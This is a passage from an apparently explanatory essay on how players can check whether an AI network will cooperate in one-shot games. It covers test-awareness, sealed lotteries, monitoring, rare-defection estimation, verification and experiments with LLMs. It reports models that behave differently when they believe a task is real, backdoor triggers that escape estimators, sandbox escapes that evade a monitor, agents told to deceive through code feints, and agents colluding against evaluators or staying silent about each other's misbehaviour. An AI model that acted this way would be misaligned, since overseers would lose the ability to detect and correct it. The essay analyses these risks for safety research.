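If a network can only partly distinguish tests from the real game, testing can still limit the risk of defection. Suppose that no kind of input is more than K times as common in the real game as in the tests. A network that defects on a share e of test inputs then defects on at most a share Ke of real ones. For n independent tests, the chance that a network passes them all and then defects in the real game is at most about 0.37K/(n + 1). With 999 tests and K at 10, that is 0.37 per cent. If a sign appears only in the real game,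 K is infinite and the tests no longer limit the risk.

For this reason, the 96 per cent figure does not show on its own that tests are useless. A model that suspects a test just as often in real use cannot tell tests from real use. A network that defected whenever it did not suspect a test would also defect in 4 per cent of tests. Six independent tests would expose it about 22 per cent of the time, which is enough to deter its owner in the running example.

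The dangerous network cooperates by default and defects only when it has strong evidence that the game is real. To estimate this risk, an examiner has to know how often models become confident that a task is real, both in real tasks and in tests.

### Making the real decision look like a test

One way to make tests harder for models to recognize is to make them more realistic. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often in this simulation than in Petri, the open-source test framework it builds on. AISI also checked whether models could tell the simulated sessions from records of its own staff using a coding agent. It then ran summaries of the staff's real tasks through the simulation to separate clues in the task from clues in the environment.

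*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a more direct method, in which the new model continues real conversations that users had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. OpenAI reports that these realistic contexts seem to reduce test awareness significantly. However, the method captures only risks common enough to appear in current traffic, and an unusual, high-stakes deal between two companies may have no precedent there. If the network uses tools, the examiner also has to recreate the files and systems the network would find. Realistic tests also do not protect against a code word that the owner adds to the real prompt.

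The two sides can avoid imitation altogether by having the network answer 1,000 prompts and only then drawing the real one at random. Before the draw, the network's owner seals all the answers with a cryptographic commitment. After the draw, the owner opens the other 999 answers, and the other player's program defects if any of them is a defection. The answer to the drawn prompt becomes the network's move.

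The network can't detect which prompt is the real decision, because the real one is picked only after the network answers. The chance of deception is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, and would be even if the owner had written the answers by hand.

The scheme works only for a move that the players can fix in advance and carry out automatically. If the network still has to negotiate, deliver goods or operate live systems after the draw, it has new opportunities to defect. The network can also recognise that a task is part of such a lottery and behave differently in games without one, so its record in lotteries is weak evidence of how it will behave in other games.

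Where a sealed move is impossible, the other player can monitor the network in the real game. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. In a one-shot game, monitoring helps only if it stops a defection before it takes effect. In a repeated game, detecting a defection afterwards also helps, because the other player can then stop cooperating.

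Monitoring is also becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than expected. In one experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox (a restricted computing environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

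### Estimating rare defections from the weights

An examiner who has the weights can try to estimate how often the network would defect without waiting for a defection to occur. Wu and Hilton (2024) call this low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a paper from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). They start from the problem that sampling gives almost no information about how likely very rare outputs are. In a million samples, an output with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and one with probability 10⁻²⁰ will both almost always be absent.

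They study small language models that always choose the most likely next token, and they estimate how often a particular token comes out on top. This matches a program game in which the network has to end a negotiation with the single token C or D. They compare two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token and corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as it would normally be, that input counts for only a thousandth.
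- Activation extrapolation records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token.

One extrapolation method, QLD, splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 10,000 recordings yield 100 million combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but they often are not.

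Wu and Hilton found that both approaches beat ordinary sampling and that importance sampling worked better of the two. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities before comparing them, and an examiner would not have those probabilities. They found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable input and returns an estimate of zero.

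Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, breaks a very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a collection of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, and replaces the rest with varied copies of the ones it kept. It then raises the threshold for closeness and repeats the process. If each round keeps half of the collection, 30 rounds correspond to a probability of (1/2)³⁰, or about one in a billion.

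The largest model in the experiments had four layers, and the true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, GA-AMLS was more accurate than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD tends to overestimate, so it can do better when underestimates are penalized much more heavily than overestimates.

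For a player who faces ruinous losses, underestimating the probability of defection is worse than overestimating it. The Itakura–Saito loss, a standard measure of error, also penalizes underestimates more heavily. For a true probability a and an estimate b, it equals a/b − ln(a/b) − 1. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high gives 1.4, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. By this measure, the player should prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

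None of these methods gives a guarantee against a rival. The accuracy of GA-AMLS depends on how well its fitted distribution matches the network's real activations, and an owner could train a network so that they match poorly. The estimates also apply only to the input distribution the examiner specifies. If the trigger for defection is a random 128-bit code, an ordinary input contains it with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. An accurate estimate of the probability of defection would then be practically zero, even though the owner can supply the code in the real game.

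Cryptography also limits what these methods can detect. A practical estimator that reliably gave different results for clean and altered networks would detect the alteration. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' proof about readable weights rules out such an estimator for the networks it covers, unless its cryptographic assumption is false. The methods are better suited to accidental faults, which nobody has designed to escape detection.

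### Extrapolating from near misses

An examiner can also look for near misses in ordinary tests. A language model that chooses its words partly at random may answer C every time and still give D a small probability, which varies by prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest such probability rises predictably with the number of prompts.

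For example, suppose the highest probability of D is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts, 10⁻⁵ among 1,000 and 10⁻⁴ among 10,000. If the pattern continues, the highest probability among 10 million prompts should be about 1 in 10. Jones and colleagues could forecast several kinds of harmful behaviour this way for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works for large language models whose internal workings nobody understands.

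Extrapolating from test results assumes that the pattern in the tests continues beyond them. A network with a planted trigger can give defection (D) the same tiny probability on every ordinary prompt and a probability close to 1 when the trigger appears. Tests that use only ordinary prompts would not reveal this jump.

### Proved bounds on the defection rate

Probabilistic network verification calculates bounds on the defection rate that hold with certainty, so there is no failure probability δ. The verifier divides the possible inputs into boxes and tries to prove for each box that the network always cooperates or always defects there. If it proves cooperation for boxes containing 97 per cent of the probability and defection for boxes containing 1 per cent, the defection rate is between 1 and 3 per cent, because the remaining 2 per cent is undecided. Splitting the undecided boxes narrows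 the range.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) cut the time for several benchmarks from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. Under mild conditions, the bounds can become as tight as the user wants, but the networks are small. In one benchmark, the networks are for aircraft collision avoidance and have five inputs and 300 units. Halving the range of every input once produces 32 boxes with five inputs, but about 10³⁰¹ with 1,000.

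Even a tight bound may not exclude a trigger. In the example above, the undecided 2 per cent could contain one. To rule that out, the verifier has to decide every box, which is ordinary verification.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained versions of a small transformer with one attention layer, which picks the largest of a few numbers. Checking every possible list of numbers gives the model's exact accuracy, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the list. Compact proofs use an understanding of the network's algorithm to check fewer cases. These shorter proofs need far less computation but guarantee a lower accuracy.

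Researchers can fully explain only very small networks. In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC considered more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Substantial work on a 432-parameter network had not led to a full explanation.

Even a compact proof for a large network might not rule out defection, because these proofs concern average performance. If a proof guaranteed cooperation on 99.9 per cent of inputs, the owner could still place a trigger in the other 0.1 per cent and use it in the real game. To exclude this, the proof would have to cover the actual input, as FairBot's does, or every input the owner could bring about.

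## Experiments on cooperation with partial information

Researchers have tested imperfect evidence about a counterpart in small games played by short programs, trained networks and language models. Depending on the experiment, a player receives a list of possible counterparts, a similarity score or the counterpart's source code. No player receives a statistical certificate based on random tests, and only one experiment includes agents instructed to deceive. The results therefore show how players respond to imperfect evidence, but not whether the evidence would remain reliable if a rival tried to appear cooperative and then defect.

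### Eight programs with beliefs instead of code

Duclaux and colleagues built a game from eight programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, and two are DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four run their counterpart against very simple programs and base their move on the result. As in the theorem on undetectable deviations, each program receives only a belief about its counterpart.

1. For each program in the belief, it works out whether it would cooperate if it were certain of facing that program.
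2. It adds up the probabilities of the programs with which it would cooperate.
3. It cooperates if the total is at least α, its caution level.

Suppose DupocBot's belief gives 50 per cent to another DupocBot, 35 per cent to the program that always cooperates and 15 per cent to the one that always defects. It can prove that the first two would cooperate, so the total probability of cooperation is 85 per cent. It cooperates if its caution level is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.9.

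Unlike the original, this version of DupocBot can be exploited. In the example, it cooperates even if the counterpart is actually the program that always defects. Its proofs are correct, but they are about the other two programs. The proofs also show only what a counterpart does when it is certain that it faces DupocBot. In the real game, the counterpart also has only a belief about which program it faces, and that belief may lead it to defect.

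The researchers constructed the beliefs from two measures of the distance between programs. The behavioural measure counts how many of eight opponents two programs act differently against. The syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program. A belief gives the most weight to the actual counterpart and less to programs further away. One setting controls how quickly the weights fall, and therefore the transparency level t. This level is the share of the uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that a random draw from the belief removes. At t = 0.48, the remaining uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between three equally likely programs.

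Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria for values of t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, using payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. The table gives the lowest t at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution level α | Lowest t, behavioural measure | Lowest t, syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
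| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency (t) increases. With a caution level of 0.8 and the behavioural measure, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. At t = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no population above the threshold ended there. Below the threshold, populations nearly always settled on defection, but in three narrow ranges of t they cycled among several programs, with mutual cooperation in about 20 per cent of games.

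The jump occurs partly because a program changes its move as soon as its total reaches α, so a tiny increase in t can change who cooperates with whom. A program with a caution level of 1 needs certainty, but without full transparency it still assigns some probability to the program that always defects.

### What a fixed library leaves out

A player in this game can depart from an agreement only by switching to another of the eight programs. Each program produces different beliefs, so every departure can be detected and the undetectable-deviations theorem does not apply. The theorem would apply if the game included a ninth program that matched DupocBot on everything the measure covers and then defected.

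The beliefs are also unusually helpful because the actual counterpart is always the most likely program in them. A program that picked the top entry would identify its counterpart at any t above 0. The thresholds therefore apply to one cautious way of using a belief and are not the minimum information that cooperation requires.

Even under full transparency, the choice of programs has some effect on cooperation. All 1,000 simulated populations of the original eight programs reached full cooperation, but the share fell to 97.5 per cent when Duclaux and colleagues added two more programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. They tested partial transparency only with the original eight.

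The thresholds also depend on the unsolved bounded consistency problem, because DupocBot's move against two of the eight programs depends on whether certain proofs fit into its budget. The table assumes they do not. If they do, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, then disappear again as transparency rises.

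The experiment does not cover ruinous payoffs either. The limit of about 0.4 per cent on the risk of defection would correspond to a caution level of 0.996. In this library, a player that cautious would need a value of t between the thresholds for 0.9 and 1.

### A single similarity score

The players in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* have even less information, since each sees only one number for how different the two players' policies are. The paper proves that, for any outcome that Tennenholtz's copy-recognising programs can sustain, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. In the proof, the measure is 0 if both players submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its part in the outcome after a 0 and punishes the other player after a 1.

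One bit of information supports the same range of outcomes as full access to the code. But this bit is always correct and reveals every departure, so it amounts to a perfect certificate. Noise can reduce cooperation considerably. With bell-curve noise and payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two players who cooperate below a chosen threshold will cooperate at most half the time in any equilibrium.

The researchers also tested whether neural networks can learn to cooperate this way. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a network's move is a list of numbers that depends on a random input. The move is more cooperative the closer it is to the output of one fixed function, and less cooperative the closer it is to the output of another. Adding 6 to every payoff gives the running example, with 5 for full mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Each network receives the average difference between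 the two networks' outputs, plus noise.

Two randomly initialised networks took turns training to maximise their own payoff against each other. In all 26 runs they ended close to mutual defection, with an average payoff of 0.74 on the scale of the running example. The average is below 1 because the networks did not match the defecting function exactly. Neither network learned to cooperate with similar counterparts, because doing so gains a network nothing unless its counterpart already does the same.

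In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against its own copy and against random networks. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. After this stage, the two networks cooperated almost fully, but they quickly unlearned some of this cooperation when they trained against each other as before. They reached partial cooperation in 26 of the 28 runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about 3.2, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

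The score in this experiment measures how similarly the networks behave in the game, which makes it more relevant than a comparison of code. Each network would also have exploited any weakness it found in the other during training. But neither learned to recognise a defector trained to look similar. The researchers warn that a network that can distinguish copies from random networks may still cooperate with opponents that are too different from it.

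### Language models that trust a similarity score

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports how nine language models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma after the researchers gave them a score, from 0 to 100 per cent, for how similar the other player was to them. At first, the score had no basis. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, eight of the models defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, chose more or less at random.

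Six models moved from full defection at a similarity score of 0 to full cooperation at 100 per cent, with most of the change between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent of cases when the score was 80 per cent, but it never cooperated at 100 per cent. These rates are rough because the researchers sampled each decision only ten times. Three models sometimes cooperated even when the researchers told them only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

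The researchers then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, personality tests, exam questions, coin tosses and die rolls. The source made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when these came from coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated such scores as noise, and even they cooperated when the score was 100 per cent, one in about a quarter of cases and the other in about two thirds.

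The last part of the study used real similarity scores. The researchers either calculated how often two models gave the same answers or showed each model the other's answers and reasoning and asked it to judge how similar the two were. The models then played each other with these scores. The table shows how much of the possible gain over mutual defection they achieved on average.

| Source of the score | Agreement between answers | Models' own judgement |
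|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Personality test | 71% | 63% |
| Decision theory problems | 43% | 55% |
| Difficult exam questions | 2% | 62% |

The models often gave different answers to the exam questions, so the calculated similarity scores were low and nearly all the models defected. When the models read each other's reasoning, they judged themselves to be similar anyway and cooperated much more. The extra cooperation came from more generous judgement, not better evidence about the counterpart's next move, which is a warning for conditional cooperators.

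None of these scores proves that a model will cooperate, because two models may agree on moral dilemmas and still treat each other differently in a Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, would exploit any model that relied on a high score and cooperated with it. No player tried to deceive another in these experiments, but the researchers caution that in real use someone could manipulate AI agents with made-up scores.

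### Learning with full access to parameters

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study players whose behaviour depends directly on each other's parameters. In the simplest version each player i chooses one number θᵢ, and the probability that it cooperates is

pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ),

where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coupling γ measures how strongly a player reacts to the other's number. If γ is 0, each player's behaviour depends only on its own choice.

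Both players then adjust their numbers in small steps, each in the direction that raises its own payoff. Starting from the point where both cooperate half the time, they move towards cooperation if γ is greater than

γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

In the running example, γ* is 1/5. If a player raises its number slightly, its own probability of cooperating rises by a small amount and the other player's rises by γ times that amount. The player loses 1 point per unit of increase in its own probability and gains 5 per unit of increase in the other's, so raising the number benefits it if 5γ is greater than 1. Block and Levine's minimum detection rate without false alarms is also 1/5, since in both cases a player gives up 1 point for a chance to influence 5.

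Todorov and colleagues confirmed the formula in simulations of four games. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which γ* is 3/7, players learned to cooperate when the coupling was 1.5 and to defect when it was 0.

However, players can learn to cooperate without reaching an equilibrium. At a coupling of 0.7, which is also above the threshold, full cooperation is unstable. Suppose both players have reached the highest permitted number, 5, and cooperate almost always. If one drops to −4.5, it cooperates only 27 per cent of the time, while the other still cooperates 86 per cent of the time. The player who dropped then earns almost 4 points instead of 3. Small drops do not raise a player's score as this large one does, so an examiner who tested only small changes would miss the problem.

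The researchers also had the players use small neural networks to learn the coupling itself. Players that started above the threshold kept cooperating, but those that started with no coupling did not reliably learn it. As with the networks that were given a similarity score, cooperation was possible but seldom emerged from scratch under ordinary training. These experiments all assume full and accurate access to the other player's parameters, so they don't test a certificate or a defence against deception.

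### Language models that read each other's programs

Source code gives a language model more direct evidence than a similarity score. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand such code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right in 88 per cent of cases, and in 84 per cent when they replaced all names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

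This kind of prediction is closer to a certificate than a similarity score is, because it concerns what the program will do. If the error rate were 12 per cent for both cooperators and defectors, it would easily be low enough for the running example, where a false alarm rate of 12 per cent requires a detection rate of about 30 per cent, but far too high with ruinous payoffs. The prediction also concerns how a program behaves towards an unconditional cooperator, not towards the player reading its code. Nobody wrote the 239 programs to mislead a reader, whereas a dishonest owner would look for code that the model misjudges.

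Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner included deceivers in their second experiment. Two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that played ten rounds of a game. They then read each other's code and the results, wrote new programs and played again, ten times in all. One group of agents was told only to maximise its payoff. A second was also told to avoid deception and exploitation, and a third was told to deceive wherever this helped, including through the way its code looked.

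The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative agents moderately, but did not do much better than their opponents. A second language model classified the agents' tactics. Deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often and were the only ones to use feints (code designed mainly to mislead) with any frequency. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against what they had seen in the other program.

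The researchers also used the payoffs to simulate which kind of agent would spread in a large population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins of the other player's colour at that player's expense, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

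This is encouraging for cooperation but weak evidence about one-shot games. The programs analysed each other's code most in the first round of writing, and later relied mainly on the history of play. In a repeated game, a simple tit-for-tat program can punish a deceiver without understanding its code. The deceivers also used the same model as their opponents, so they were no more capable, and they had only ten attempts to find a trick that worked.

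Lin and colleagues used o4-mini in a similar way but in games without a conflict of interest. The model read the other agent's program, wrote a program in reply, and improved it using error messages and game results. In three small games where both players always receive the same payoff, the agents quickly found the best joint outcome, even when failing to coordinate carried a 30-point penalty. In a harder task, where two agents must collect food together on a grid, results varied widely and grew worse in later steps. No player could gain by defecting, so the experiment shows that models can use each other's code to coordinate, but not that they can rely on it when the other side has a reason to mislead them.

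### When cooperation is collusion

Cooperation between AI systems is not always good for the people who use them, and Duclaux and colleagues study it mainly as a danger. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check each other, for example by having one model criticise another's arguments or report its misbehaviour. Suppose each of two models would gain by reporting the other, but both would prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting. They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where reporting is defection and mutual cooperation means neither reports the other to the overseers. A certificate that helps two companies' systems trust each other could also help two models keep quiet about each other's misbehaviour.

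Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as something the designers of a safety method should control. In their game, keeping t below the threshold prevents full cooperation. But at a caution level of 0.5 the threshold is only 0.07, and some language models cooperated after only a mention of similarity. Withholding information may therefore be difficult, especially if the models know they share a developer or a base model.

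Duclaux and colleagues also point to reports of a 2026 incident in which AI agents from OpenAI worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, apparently against their own interest. The incident shows that agents can cooperate against an evaluation, but not that they did so because they had information about each other.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* raises the same concern about similar agents colluding against users or third parties. It adds that widespread similarity can make many systems fail in the same way at once, for example in financial markets.

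An overseer may thus want models to be able to defect secretly, even though this ability makes cooperation between companies hard to secure. If a model can report its partner without the partner foreseeing it, mutual silence in a one-shot game is no longer an equilibrium.
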